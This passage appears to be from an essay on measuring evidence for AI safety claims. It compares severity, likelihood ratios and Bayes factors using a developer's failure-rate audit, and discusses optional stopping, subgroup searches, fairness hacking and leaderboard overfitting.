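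The inspectors also want to know how far above 150 the water is. If the claim "above 151" is false, the error is hardest to detect when the true mean is exactly 151. An average of 152 would then be one standard error too high, and a lower average would occur 84% of the time. Cooler water would give averages below 152 even more often, so the claim has a severity of 0.84. For "above 153", the average of 152 is one standard error below the boundary, and a lower one would occur only 16% of the time. The severity is therefore 0.16, and the result does not support the claim, because water at exactly 153 degrees would usually have given an average higher than 152.

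A claim that the mean exceeds the observed average always has a severity of 0.5 in this test. Mayo treats this as a benchmark for an unwarranted claim and asks testers to report at least one claim that their data do not warrant.

### Severity after five failures and after none

The same calculation works for failure rates. Four or fewer failures would fit the claim that the rate is above 0.5% less well than result A does, and a system with a rate of exactly 0.5% has four or fewer failures 44% of the time. One or more failures would fit the claim that the rate is below 0.3% less well than result B does, and a system with a rate of 0.3% has one or more failures 95% of the time.

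| Limit | Severity of "above the limit" after result A | Severity of "below the limit" after result B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.996 | 0.63 |
| 0.2% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 0.3% | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 0.5% | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.03 | over 0.999 |

Result A refutes the developer's claim, in the sense that the claim's denial passes with a severity of 0.996. The auditor can also conclude that the rate is above 0.2%, but not that it is above 0.5%, even though 0.5% fits the data best. By the law of likelihood, result A favours rates of 0.2% and 1% equally over the developer's limit, whereas "above 0.2%" has a severity of 0.95 and "above 1%" only 0.03. Spanos regards this kind of equal support as a serious weakness in Royall's approach, though Royall was comparing single rates and never claimed to assess statements such as "above 1%".

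With small counts, it matters whether the auditor counts results equal to the observed one as worse fits with the claim. Spanos's formula for "above" claims does count them. This makes no difference for continuous measurements and hardly any for his data on thousands of births, but after result A it raises the severity of "above 0.5%" from 0.44 to 0.62. The table uses the stricter count, which excludes them. This seems right, because a result equal to the observed one fits the claim equally well.

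Result B shows why failing to reject a claim is poor evidence for it. A system at the developer's limit would fail at least once in only 63% of runs, so a run without failures gives the claim a severity of 0.63. The same run gives the claim "below 0.3%" a severity of 0.95. The test's power, which is its probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a given alternative is true, would not have shown this, because the four-failure rule has a power of only 35% against a rate of 0.3%. An auditor who knew only that the test had not rejected the claim could therefore not rule out 0.3%, but one who knew there were no failures could. The statistician Art Owen points out in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019) that severity is always at least as high as power when a test fails to reject.

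For the original claim to reach 0.95, the developer needs 2,995 trials without a failure, compared with about 2,080 for a ratio of 8 under Zhang's law. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials. A system that fails at half the allowed rate would get through 2,995 trials without a failure only 22% of the time, and one that fails at a tenth of the allowed rate would do so 74% of the time. A developer who wants to demonstrate a limit therefore needs a system much safer than that limit.

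If one trial in 1,000 fails, the claim that the failure rate is above 0.1% has a severity of 0.37, and the claim that it is at most 0.1% has a severity of 0.26. Mayo emphasises in her blog post *Highly probable vs highly probed* that a claim and its denial can both have low severity, which could not happen if severity were the probability that a claim is true. An auditor who saw one failure should report that the test supported neither claim. This verdict is useful because developers, regulators and the press easily mistake an unrefuted safety claim for a supported one.

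Mayo does not set a single severity threshold. Spanos uses 0.9 for samples of about 10,000 and 0.7 for a sample of 20. The threshold is a convention, like the cutoff Popper declined to give, but a published table of severities lets readers apply their own.

### One white swan

Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, doubt that anyone can tell how stringent a test is without naming the alternative hypothesis. Their example is the claim that 90% of swans are white. If the alternative is that all swans are black, they argue, a stringent test needs only one swan. If the alternative is that fewer than 80% are white, one white swan provides almost no evidence and a stringent test needs a large sample.

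Mayo thinks the example shows the problem with comparing two hand-picked hypotheses. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", but it does almost nothing to rule out the other ways "90% are white" could be false. Even if only 30% of the observed swans were white, the data would still be infinitely more likely under "90% are white" than under "all swans are black". She uses the term "fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism" for treating data as good evidence for a claim because one chosen rival, out of many possible ones, predicted them much worse.

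Severity avoids the fallacy because it accounts for every way the claim could be false. After one white swan, the claim "at least 90% of swans are white" has a severity of 0.1, the probability of seeing a swan of another colour if exactly 90% are white. It takes 29 white swans in a row to reach a severity of 0.95.

A developer could commit the fallacy with result B by choosing a failure rate of 5% as the rival and treating the likelihood ratio as overwhelming support for the safety claim. A run without failures is about 7 × 10²¹ times more probable at 0.1% than at 5%, but this mostly reflects the poor choice of rival, and the claim's severity is still 0.63. Result A also favours 0.1% over 5%, even though the claim's severity there is only 0.0006.

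Both sides appeal to the 1919 eclipse expedition, which measured how far the sun bends starlight. Van Dongen and colleagues consider it an exemplary test because Einstein's and Newton's theories made sharply different predictions. Mayo describes it as a test of whether the deflection exceeded the 0.87 arcseconds that Newton's theory allowed. A larger deflection did not establish Einstein's theory, because physicists still had to rule out other explanations that would have saved Newton's. Many of these fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did. A stringent estimate of the deflection came only with radio observations of quasars in the 1960s. In Mayo's view, the expedition would have proved much less if scientists had only compared the two predictions.

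Mayo has the better case, though she acknowledges that the denial of a claim, like Zhang's complement, covers only the possibilities inside the statistical model. *Probabilistic empiricism* similarly takes "the claim is false" to mean that one of the relevant alternatives is true, and which alternatives are relevant depends on the research context.

### When the normal temperature is 100 degrees

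Van Dongen and colleagues also object that severity doesn't account for context, and argue that any theory of severe testing must consider what is normal. Suppose the plant's water is normally at 100 degrees, anything above 153 is an emergency for the ecosystem, and the inspectors again find an average of 152. The severity of the claim that the temperature is above 153 is still 0.16, yet the plant obviously needs emergency measures.

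Mayo replies that the test still uses the normal temperature, because the test statistic measures the distance from it. An average more than 50 standard errors above normal would make the inspectors suspect their thermometers. She adds that someone who infers "above 153" from an average of 152 uses a procedure that errs 84% of the time when the true mean is 153. The same reasoning would support 154 degrees, since that fits the data far better than 100 does.

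Van Dongen and colleagues are right about the arithmetic. The severity of "above 153" is the same whether the null hypothesis is 150 or 100, and Mayo's point about the test statistic does not change that. Spanos considers this an advantage. His example is the 5,152 boys and 4,717 girls born in Cyprus in 1995. At the 1% level he uses, the data reject "at most half of newborns are boys" (p = 0.000006) but not "at most 18 in 35", or 51.4% (p = 0.062). Yet "above 51.6%" has a severity of about 0.9 in both tests. The same births should give the same evidence about the share of boys.

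That seems the right answer for the water plant as well. A reader who commented on *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* said that after such a reading they would seek shelter and stop worrying about severity, but still denied that there was well-tested evidence for "above 153". Emergency measures are justified because being wrong would do so much harm, and Royall was right to separate the question of what to do from the question of evidence. A developer might likewise withdraw a system after result A without waiting for good evidence that its failure rate is above 0.5%. Van Dongen and colleagues have a point against anyone who uses severity as a decision rule, because it does not tell an auditor which limits matter or how much support to demand before acting.

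### Vague and specific claims

Van Dongen and colleagues' other main criticism is that Mayo's conditions give no credit for risky predictions. They borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which one theory predicts three days of rain in Turin next month and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. In a month of 30 days, 4,060 patterns of rain would fulfil the vaguer prediction and only one would fulfil the precise one. The precise theory's success would therefore be more impressive, as Popper would have agreed, but Mayo's definition doesn't require a claim to be specific.

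Mayo answers that a claim is risky only in relation to a test. A claim that passes severely would probably have failed if it were false, and that is the risk that matters. This works well for safety limits. After result B, the modest claim "below 1%" has a severity above 0.999, while the bolder "below 0.1%" has 0.63. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) describes the same pattern in general terms, with bolder claims getting less support from the same data. A developer who promises more must therefore run more trials and gets no extra credit for boldness, as an auditor should want.

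Outside auditing, Van Dongen and colleagues have a stronger case. Mayo's tests lead only to conclusions such as "above 150", so a theory that predicts one exact value can never pass severely as a whole. Mayo accepts this because she thinks scientists establish theories piece by piece. Someone who thinks a successful exact prediction deserves special credit will find severity unsatisfying and may prefer the Bayesian version that Van Dongen and colleagues propose. Few developers claim an exact failure rate, so the issue hardly arises for safety claims.

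They are also right that a good test needs specific alternatives at the design stage. Since no feasible test can distinguish the limit from rates just above it, the auditor has to decide what rate would be alarming before choosing a sample size. If that rate is 0.5%, then 1,000 trials may be enough, because a run without failures gives "below 0.5%" a severity of 0.99. After such a run, the developer may report that the rate is below 0.5%, but not that the evidence supports the original limit.

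### Is severity just a one-sided p-value?

Other critics doubt that severity is new. *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* calls it "a sort of P-value" under a specified alternative, and *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* traces it to p-values whose direction depends on the claim. Mayo agrees that assessing how far a value exceeds a limit is equivalent to calculating p-values for several limits. For result A, the severity of the claim "above 0.2%" is 1 minus the p-value from a test of the hypothesis "at most 0.2%".

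Owen goes further and sees no advantage in severity over a confidence interval. For result A, the one-sided 95% interval runs upwards from 0.197%, and for result B it runs from zero to 0.299%. These limits almost exactly match those with a severity of 0.95 in the table.

Mayo replies that an interval treats all the values inside it alike, while severity assesses a separate claim for each. The psychologist Brian Haig makes the same argument in Gelman and colleagues. The statistician Andrew Gelman disagrees, because nobody has to read an interval as a line between acceptable and unacceptable values. Owen and Gelman seem to be right about the numbers, since intervals at several confidence levels would contain all the information in a table of severities. Mayo adds advice on how to use the numbers, above all that a tester should not take a failure to reject a hypothesis as support for it. An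 auditor who publishes ordinary confidence limits loses nothing if readers follow that advice.

*On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) objects that severity lets the tester change the set-up after seeing the data, for example by replacing a two-sided test with a one-sided test in the direction the data point. This objection has little force in an audit because the claim sets the direction. A claim that a rate is at most 0.1%, for example, is false only if the rate is above 0.1%.

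It is less clear how far severity extends beyond simple models. The statistician Christian Robert, in his contribution to Gelman and colleagues, says he has no idea how to apply it to models with many unknown quantities. Corey Yanofsky, a data scientist, tried it on trials that can stop early after an interim look at the results. Results in such trials can be ranked as more or less extreme in more than one way, and severity depends on the ranking. He constructed a design in which severity has a real chance of never settling on the true value, however much information accumulates. An auditor who stops after seeing enough failures faces this problem, but one who runs exactly 1,000 independent trials does not.

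## What happens when evaluators search for failures or stop when they like?

Early stopping complicates severity because severity depends on results the auditor could have obtained but did not. A likelihood ratio uses only the result obtained, so the reason for stopping does not affect it. People who think the reason should not matter appeal to the likelihood principle. Under this principle, two results carry the same evidence about the hypotheses in a model if their likelihoods are proportional, meaning that one result is, say, 200 times as probable as the other under every hypothesis.

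### Two auditors with the same five failures

Suppose two auditors each find five failures in 1,000 trials. Auditor 1 planned to run 1,000 trials. Auditor 2 planned to stop at the fifth failure, which happened to come on trial 1,000. Whatever the failure rate, Auditor 2's result was 1/200 as probable as Auditor 1's, because only one in 200 arrangements of five failures in 1,000 trials ends with a failure. The 1/200 cancels out of every likelihood ratio, so both results favour a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 0.1% by a factor of 58. By the likelihood principle, the two auditors have the same evidence about the failure rate.

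The two auditors' p-values can differ. *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem* (Peña and Berger, 2017) illustrates this with a similar pair of plans. Suppose both auditors want to show that the failure rate is below 1%, so they test the null hypothesis that it is at least 1%. Auditor 1's p-value is 6.6%, the probability of five or fewer failures in 1,000 trials at a rate of 1%. Auditor 2's is 2.9%, the probability that the fifth failure takes at least 1,000 trials at that rate. At the 5% level, only Auditor 2 can reject the null hypothesis. The plan makes no difference when they test the developer's limit of 0.1%, where both p-values are 0.36%.

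Under the likelihood principle, it also doesn't matter how an auditor came by a hypothesis. A failure rate has the same likelihood whether the auditor wrote it down in advance or read it off the results. Anyone who revises beliefs by Bayes' theorem must accept these conclusions. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf prove, for finitely many hypotheses, that the principle treats two results as equivalent exactly when every Bayesian, whatever their prior beliefs, would end up with the same beliefs after either result.

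### Birnbaum's argument

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that the likelihood principle follows from two rules that most statisticians already accept. Under the sufficiency principle, two results from the same experiment are equivalent evidence if they agree on a summary that contains all the information in the data about the unknown quantity. Under the conditionality principle, when chance decides which experiment someone runs, only the experiment they run matters to the evidence. For example, if a laboratory tosses a coin to choose between a precise instrument and a crude one, the precision of the measurement depends only on the instrument that made it.

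Applied to the two auditors, the argument has four steps.

1. Imagine a third auditor who tosses a coin to choose between the two plans. If the coin selects the fixed plan and five failures follow, then by conditionality this auditor has the same evidence as Auditor 1.
2. If the coin selects the other plan and the fifth failure comes on trial 1,000, the third auditor has the same evidence as Auditor 2, again by conditionality.
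3. Within the coin-toss experiment, those two results have proportional likelihoods, so a sufficient summary need not record which plan the coin selected. By sufficiency, the two results carry the same evidence.
4. Auditors 1 and 2 therefore have the same evidence.

The same argument applies to any two results with proportional likelihoods. If it is sound, p-values, severity and every other measure that depends on unobserved results should be rejected, at least as measures of evidence.

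Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, objects that the steps are incompatible. She reads conditionality as an instruction to calculate error rates from the plan the auditor actually used, but thinks step 3 requires averaging over both plans, and an auditor cannot follow both rules at once. Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, replies that Birnbaum's conditionality principle is only a claim that two situations carry the same evidence, with no instruction about error rates. He agrees with Mayo that the likelihood principle does not follow from her version, but thinks she has refuted a principle that Birnbaum never used.

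Another objection concerns the last step of Birnbaum's proof, where "the same evidence" passes along a chain of comparisons. Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, argues that this step omits a hypothesis, and that adding it makes sufficiency unnecessary and leaves the result dependent on a known flaw in conditionality that makes it "almost vacuous". The flaw arises because an experiment may contain two random features, and the accuracy of an estimate can depend on which one the analyst holds fixed. Peña and Berger answer that if each experimental result has one correct conclusion, sameness of evidence must pass along the chain. They think the unexpected equivalences are what make the theorem interesting.

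The mathematics now seems settled for experiments with finitely many results and hypotheses. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They use a broad form of conditionality that covers any random feature whose probabilities don't depend on the unknown quantity. In their setting, it implies the likelihood principle without assuming sufficiency, and four conditionality steps are enough to connect any two results with proportional likelihoods. They leave open whether conditionality should mean strict equality of evidence. Mayo can still dispute this, and Dawid concedes that restricting Birnbaum's premises is logically sound, though he says it "reeks of adhockery".

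Birnbaum had given up the likelihood principle by 1969. In *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'*, Lew (2015) attributes the change to an example in which likelihoods always seemed to favour the wrong hypothesis, and argues that Birnbaum had analysed it incorrectly. But Birnbaum also had a more general complaint, which Mayo shares, that likelihoods gave him no way to control the probability of misreading the evidence.

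### Searching 100 groups of inputs

Suppose a developer claims that its system fails no more than 1% of the time on any group of inputs. An auditor divides the inputs into 100 groups, runs 100 trials on each, and looks for the group with the most failures. Every group in fact has a failure rate of exactly 1%, so the claim is true.

| Failures in a group | Likelihood ratio for 5% over 1% | Chance of at least this many in one group chosen beforehand | Chance of at least this many in some group |
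|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 1.8% | 84% |
| 5 | 62 | 0.34% | 29% |
| 6 | 324 | 0.05% | 5.2% |
| 7 | 1,690 | 0.007% | 0.7% |

Five failures in one group favour a failure rate of 5% over 1% by a factor of about 62, nearly double Royall's benchmark for strong evidence. By the likelihood principle, that ratio means the same whether the auditor tested only that group or picked it out of 100. An error statistician treats these as different tests. If the true rate is 1% in every group, as the developer claims, an auditor who tests one group has about a 1 in 290 chance of finding five or more failures, while an auditor who tests 100 groups has a 29% chance of finding at least one group that bad.

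The simplest correction for a search, due to Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 groups, a 5% level becomes 0.05% for each group, and the auditor needs seven failures, since six just miss the cutoff. This makes real problems harder to find. A group that fails 5% of the time will produce seven or more failures in only 23% of audits, but five or more in 56%. Running another 100 trials on the suspicious group is often better. If its rate is only 1%, the chance of five or more failures in the new trials is again 0.34%, because the auditor chose the group before running them.

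### Testing until the claim fails

An evaluator can also keep collecting data until a test rejects the hypothesis. In an example made famous by the Bayesian statistician Leonard Savage, a researcher tests whether the average of a normally distributed quantity is exactly zero. After every measurement, the researcher checks whether the sample average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual cutoff for a two-sided test at the 5% level. If it isn't, the researcher takes another measurement. Even if the true average is zero, the researcher will eventually reject the hypothesis with probability 1.

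This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. As data accumulate, the sample average gets closer to zero, but its distance from zero in standard errors keeps reaching larger extremes, so it eventually crosses any fixed line. The chance of a false rejection is 5% with one test, about 19% with ten equally spaced tests, and about 37% with a hundred. In Mayo's version, the researcher first crosses the line at the 169th measurement. Another researcher who had planned 169 measurements and got the same average would have the same likelihoods, but could properly report a p-value of 5%.

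If a system's failure rate is exactly at the safety limit, an auditor who keeps testing will sooner or later reject the claim that it meets the limit. A rate well below the limit gives the developer some protection, because the evidence tends to favour the claim more as testing continues. A developer whose system is slightly worse than the limit can likewise keep testing until a lucky stretch makes it look better. This may not work, but the chance that it does can be far higher than the 5% error rate the developer would report.

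Likelihood ratios are only partly protected against auditors who stop when they like. If the two failure rates being compared are fixed in advance, the ratio is seldom badly misleading, whatever the stopping rule. For example, if the true rate is 0.1%, the ratio for 0.5% over 0.1% has at most a 1 in 32 chance of ever reaching 32. This protection disappears if the rival can be whichever value fits the data best. In Savage's example, the ratio for the best-fitting average over zero is 6.8 when the sample average is 1.96 standard errors from zero, and 32 when it is 2.63 away. Even if the true average is zero, a researcher who keeps sampling is certain to reach both ratios eventually, and any higher one.

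### Is the fault in the hypothesis or the test?

Royall's answer to such examples was that the probability of obtaining misleading evidence matters when someone plans a study, but after the data are in, he wrote in 2000, "these probabilities are not relevant for interpreting the results". Wagenmakers similarly thinks that mathematics contradicts the feeling that optional stopping is a kind of cheating. Mayo points out that his mathematics already assumes a measure of evidence that obeys the likelihood principle.

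Bayesians add, as Royall did about the trick deck, that prior doubt guards against suspicious hypotheses. This works rather well for the 100 groups. Suppose someone thinks that either every group fails 1% of the time or one group, equally likely to be any of them, fails 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a group with five failures is then averaged with the ratios for the 99 other groups, most of which look fine. The average ratio against the developer's claim is typically about 1.05, which is practically no evidence. In 1966 Jerome Cornfield made a related argument about stopping. Anyone who worries about rejecting a true hypothesis must think it could be true, and should therefore give it some prior probability.

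Mayo thinks this misidentifies the problem. In her example, a clinical trial shows no benefit from a drug, so the researchers search the data for a subgroup of patients who did better on it. Her objection is that the search would probably have found some such subgroup even if the drug did nothing, and it applies whether or not the subgroup is medically plausible. She compares the researchers to a marksman who fires at a barn and then draws a target around the tightest cluster of holes. She also quotes the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley, who asked why anyone's knowledge of a quantity should depend on the experiment used to measure it. If it shouldn't, a Bayesian cannot lower the prior just because the researchers searched.

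For audits, Mayo's answer seems more useful. The ratio of 1.05 depends on a reader who knows about the search and spreads the doubt evenly across the groups, which neither the developer nor a critic has much reason to do. Outsiders can check whether an auditor followed a published plan, but not what the auditor believed. Still, Royall could point to an awkward consequence of her approach. The same five failures in the same group refute the claim if the auditor tested only that group, but not if the auditor also tested 99 others.

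### Searches that improve a test

Mayo accepts some searches. When police search a database for someone whose DNA matches a crime-scene sample, they are looking for a hypothesis that fits the data, but the search makes their conclusion better tested because somebody certainly left the sample, the matching procedure is reliable, and everyone who doesn't match is ruled out. She gives a similar account of research on the drug thalidomide. Researchers already knew that it caused birth defects in humans, and tried several kinds of animal before they found a breed of rabbit that showed the same effect.

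A search can mislead when it could easily have found the same thing even if the conclusion were false. Searching the 100 groups has this problem, because a group that fails 1% of the time will sometimes fail five times in 100 by luck. But an auditor can safely try a million prompts to test the claim that a system never gives out a password, because no search will produce a counterexample if the claim is true. The remaining danger is grading errors. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 100,000, a million prompts will yield about ten false alarms, so a person should read whatever it flags.

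### Fairness measures and explanations

Mayo (2025), *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, describes a talk in which she argued that people who criticise misleading audits of AI systems already think like error statisticians. They object that the method would easily have produced the same reassuring finding even if the system were bad. Someone who accepts the likelihood principle cannot make that objection to the evidence itself. Her two main examples were searches for a flattering measure of fairness and for a flattering explanation.

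Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, distinguish searching across groups of people from searching across measures. In a simulation, they gave each of 100 people 1,000 random yes-or-no characteristics and applied an algorithm that treated everyone alike. By chance, the algorithm still appeared to discriminate on some characteristics. This is the same problem as with the 100 groups of inputs, and they recommend the same Bonferroni correction. They also recommend deciding beforehand which characteristics to examine.

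Correcting for multiple comparisons can also help a company hide a disparity. Meding and Hagendorff trained an algorithm to predict how much medical care people use and examined 134 characteristics, including race. On one measure, which compares how often the algorithm correctly identifies heavy users in each group, the racial gap was 12.1 percentage points, with an ordinary 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After correction for 134 comparisons, the interval widened to between −9.3 and 33.4, so the gap was no longer statistically significant. A company could seek this result by adding 133 characteristics that nobody had asked about. Meding and Hagendorff note that companies, unlike scientists looking for a discovery, may well prefer an insignificant result. Fixing the list of characteristics in advance is therefore useful only if someone also checks that each one belongs on it.

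No statistical correction solves the problem of searching across measures, because the measures can disagree even without chance variation. In the same medical data, 4 of 12 fairness measures pointed to bias against white people and 8 to bias against black people. Meding and Hagendorff discuss the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants. Both claims could be true because the two groups reoffended at different rates overall. Evaluators therefore can't test the claim that a system is fair until someone has chosen a measure and defended the choice.

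*How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (2023) uses the COMPAS data to show how a developer might defend a discriminatory system one decision at a time. Zhou and Joachims divided 6,172 defendants into 4,937 reference cases and 1,235 test cases. A justification could cite one or two features, such as the type of charge and the number of earlier convictions, but never race, sex or age. It counted as valid if reference cases with those features had reoffended significantly more or less often than the whole reference group. They tried every combination and deliberately did not correct for the number they tried.

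For 846 of the 1,235 defendants (68%), they found valid justifications for both a high-risk and a low-risk verdict. They then tested four decision systems, including one that sorted defendants by race.

| System | Share of decisions with a valid justification |
|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 92% |
| COMPAS | 91% |
| Sorting by race | 88% |
| Random choice | 83% |

A defendant who receives a justification that checks out learns almost nothing, because a racist system would supply one 88% of the time. Zhou and Joachims conclude that auditors should measure a system's decisions as a whole and not rely on explanations from the organisation they are auditing.

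### Does climbing a leaderboard do any harm?

Machine-learning researchers compare their models on public test sets and repeatedly submit improved versions. In many contests, a leaderboard shows each entry's score on part of the test data, and the organisers keep the rest hidden for the final ranking. A contestant can exploit the leaderboard without learning anything about the task. For example, they can submit many sets of random answers to yes-or-no questions, keep the sets that score above half, and combine them by majority vote. The public score rises steadily, while the score on the hidden data stays at about half.

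After Mayo's talk, the philosopher Ben Jantzen argued that leaderboards therefore violate her severity requirement. Mayo defended them, pointing to the hidden data and the limits on submissions. The computer scientist Ben Recht doubted that the problem arises in practice. According to Mayo, Recht's formal analysis implies that contestants should be able to climb the leaderboard with models that do badly on hidden data, but he doesn't see this happening and admits he has no idea why.

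The evidence largely supports Recht, at least for contests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which he co-wrote, compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little sign of substantial harm. Recht and colleagues also built a new version of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled pictures, and tested years of published models on it. A blog post, *train test split* (2025), reports Recht's conclusion that a reused test set remains surprisingly effective for comparing models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, which Recht also co-wrote, offers one explanation. Competing models make much the same predictions, so trying a thousand of them is far less likely to produce a high score by luck than trying a thousand unrelated guesses.

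The Kaggle results are less comforting for safety claims. Mayo noticed that the researchers often obtained low p-values when they tested whether public and final accuracy were identical, which suggests real, though perhaps small, differences. A gap of 0.1 percentage points hardly matters in a contest over which model recognises more dogs, but it would double the failure rate of a system at a developer's limit of one failure in 1,000 tasks. Jantzen's other complaint, that a benchmark may not resemble the situations in which people will use the system, also remains.

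The statistician Christian Hennig, commenting on Mayo's post, worried more about ordinary research papers than about contests. Researchers tune their own method until it does well on the data they have chosen, and put much less effort into the methods they compare it to. This is hard to correct for because nobody knows how many versions they tried. Hennig thinks that severe tests would need people who don't care which method wins. Mayo asked why self-interested competitors couldn't provide the check by pointing out unfair comparisons. That may work when rivals can run the same benchmark, but they usually can't rerun a developer's internal safety tests.

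## Do Bayesian methods refute a single claim?

Bayesian methods give the developer's claim a probability, which neither Royall's ratios nor Mayo's severities do. If that probability fell low enough, an auditor could reasonably call the claim refuted. To calculate it, the auditor needs a prior distribution, which specifies how probable each failure rate was before the test began.

### Giving the claim a probability

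Royall left out composite claims because they have no definite likelihood without a prior. A Bayesian auditor supplies a prior and uses it to take a weighted average of the likelihoods of the rates the claim permits. The same kind of average over rates above 0.1% gives the likelihood of the claim's denial. The Bayes factor is the first average divided by the second. The auditor multiplies the claim's odds before the test by the Bayes factor to get its odds afterwards, then converts those odds into the claim's posterior probability.

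The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every rate from zero to 100% as equally plausible. With this prior, the posterior probability that the rate is at most 0.1% after result A (five failures in 1,000 trials) is about 0.0006. That looks like a refutation of a single claim, and the auditor did not have to choose a specific rival.

But the claim's low posterior probability comes mostly from the prior. The claim covers a thousandth of the range from zero to 100%, so a uniform prior gives it a probability of only 0.001 before the first trial. Result A raised the odds against it from 999 to 1 to about 1,690 to 1, a factor of only 1.7. On the usual Bayesian definition, which van Dongen and colleagues adopt, data count against a hypothesis if they lower its probability. Result A therefore counts against the claim, but the scale van Dongen and colleagues use labels any Bayes factor between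 1 and 3 "anecdotal".

An auditor who thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false could instead give half the prior probability to rates up to 0.1% and half to higher rates, spreading each half evenly. The Bayes factor is still 1.7, and the claim's posterior probability is 37%. The claim remains this plausible after five failures, even though it allows for one on average, because the prior gives substantial weight to very high failure rates.

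### How high might the failure rate be?

In a simpler comparison, the prior determines whether result A supports a failure rate of 0.1% or counts against it. The probability of result A is 0.00305 if the rate is exactly 0.1%. If the auditor spreads the prior for higher rates evenly up to 100%, the average probability under those rates is 0.0010, so the result favours 0.1% by a factor of about 3. If the auditor spreads it only up to 1%, the average is 0.104, and the same result counts against 0.1% by a factor of about 34.

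Nearly all the rates that predict five failures reasonably well are below 2%. A system that fails half the time would fail about 500 times in 1,000 trials, so result A is practically impossible at that rate. Including such high rates in the denial lowers the denial's average likelihood. When its prior extends to about 33%, the Bayes factor switches from favoring the denial to favoring the claim.

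The next table shows this for result A. A Bayes factor below 1 means that the data favour the developer's limit.

| Highest rate allowed by the denial | Bayes factor against "exactly 0.1%" | Bayes factor against "at most 0.1%" | Posterior probability of "at most 0.1%", from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 31 | 163 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 34 | 175 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 17 | 5.5% |
| 100% | 0.33 | 1.7 | 37% |

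*Bayesian inference for psychology* (Wagenmakers, Marsman and colleagues, 2017) gives an everyday example of the same mechanism. In the first 46 American presidential elections, candidates who were taller than their opponents tended to win more of the popular vote, with a correlation of 0.39. The Bayes factor for a correlation over no correlation is 6.33 if the prior treats all correlations from −1 to 1 as equally plausible, and 12.61 if it allows only positive ones. Halving the range doubles the prior probability of the correlations that fit the data, which almost doubles the Bayes factor.

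*The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (Lovric, 2025) proves that a reversal like the one in the table is always possible in a standard textbook problem. The null hypothesis is that the mean of a normally distributed quantity is exactly zero, and the alternative gives the mean a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. Any result that is significant at the 5% level favours the alternative if the prior is narrow enough and the null hypothesis if it is wide enough. If 50 observations average two standard errors from zero, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.8 gives a Bayes factor of 1.2 for the alternative, and a prior with a standard deviation of 1.5 gives a Bayes factor of 1.5 for the null hypothesis. Reversing a stronger result takes a wider prior. If the average is three standard errors from zero, the Bayes factor favours the null hypothesis only when the prior's standard deviation exceeds 12.7.

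Lovric concludes that Bayes factors are less objective than some of their proponents claim. The usual defence is that the two analysts are testing different hypotheses. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) takes this view, describing priors as formal statements of different theoretical commitments. This seems logically right, since "the system fails somewhat too often" and "the system might fail at any rate at all" are different hypotheses, and result A is much better evidence for the former. But denying a safety claim only means saying that the failure rate is above 0.1%, without specifying how far above.

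The choice of prior also lets developers exaggerate the evidence for a safety claim. After result B (no failures in 1,000 trials), the Bayes factor in favour of the claim is about 1,700 if the denial covers failure rates up to 100%, but only 15.5 if it stops at 1%. A developer can therefore get a larger Bayes factor by giving weight to rates it does not consider plausible, such as 50%. This resembles choosing 5% as a rival, which Mayo criticises as non-exhaustive contrastivism, except that here the hypotheses cover every possible rate and the poor choice is hidden in the weights. Auditors can guard against this by fixing the prior before testing and publishing the Bayes factor for a range of priors, as in the table. These factors are quick to calculate in models this simple.

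### The Jeffreys–Lindley effect

More data would not necessarily settle a disagreement about the prior. Suppose an auditor runs a million trials and finds 1,086 failures, when a rate of exactly 0.1% would produce 1,000 on average. The p-value is about 0.38%, almost the same as for result A. But with a prior spread evenly over higher rates up to 100%, the Bayes factor in favour of exactly 0.1% is about 330, up from 3 for result A. Another hundredfold increase in trials, with the same p-value, would make it roughly ten times larger.

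This is the Jeffreys–Lindley effect, which Dennis Lindley presented as a paradox in 1957. As the sample grows, a result with a fixed p-value gets closer to the null hypothesis, and fewer of the alternative's rates predict it well. Because the alternative spreads its probability over the whole range, its average likelihood shrinks relative to the null's. Wagenmakers and Ly (2022), in *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*, trace the argument to Harold Jeffreys, who showed that, for a fixed p-value, the evidence for a point null hypothesis grows with the square root of the sample size. He concluded that nobody should reject such a hypothesis at a fixed number of standard errors. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* mentions a test for extrasensory perception with a p-value of 0.003 and a Bayes factor of 12 in favour of there being no such ability.

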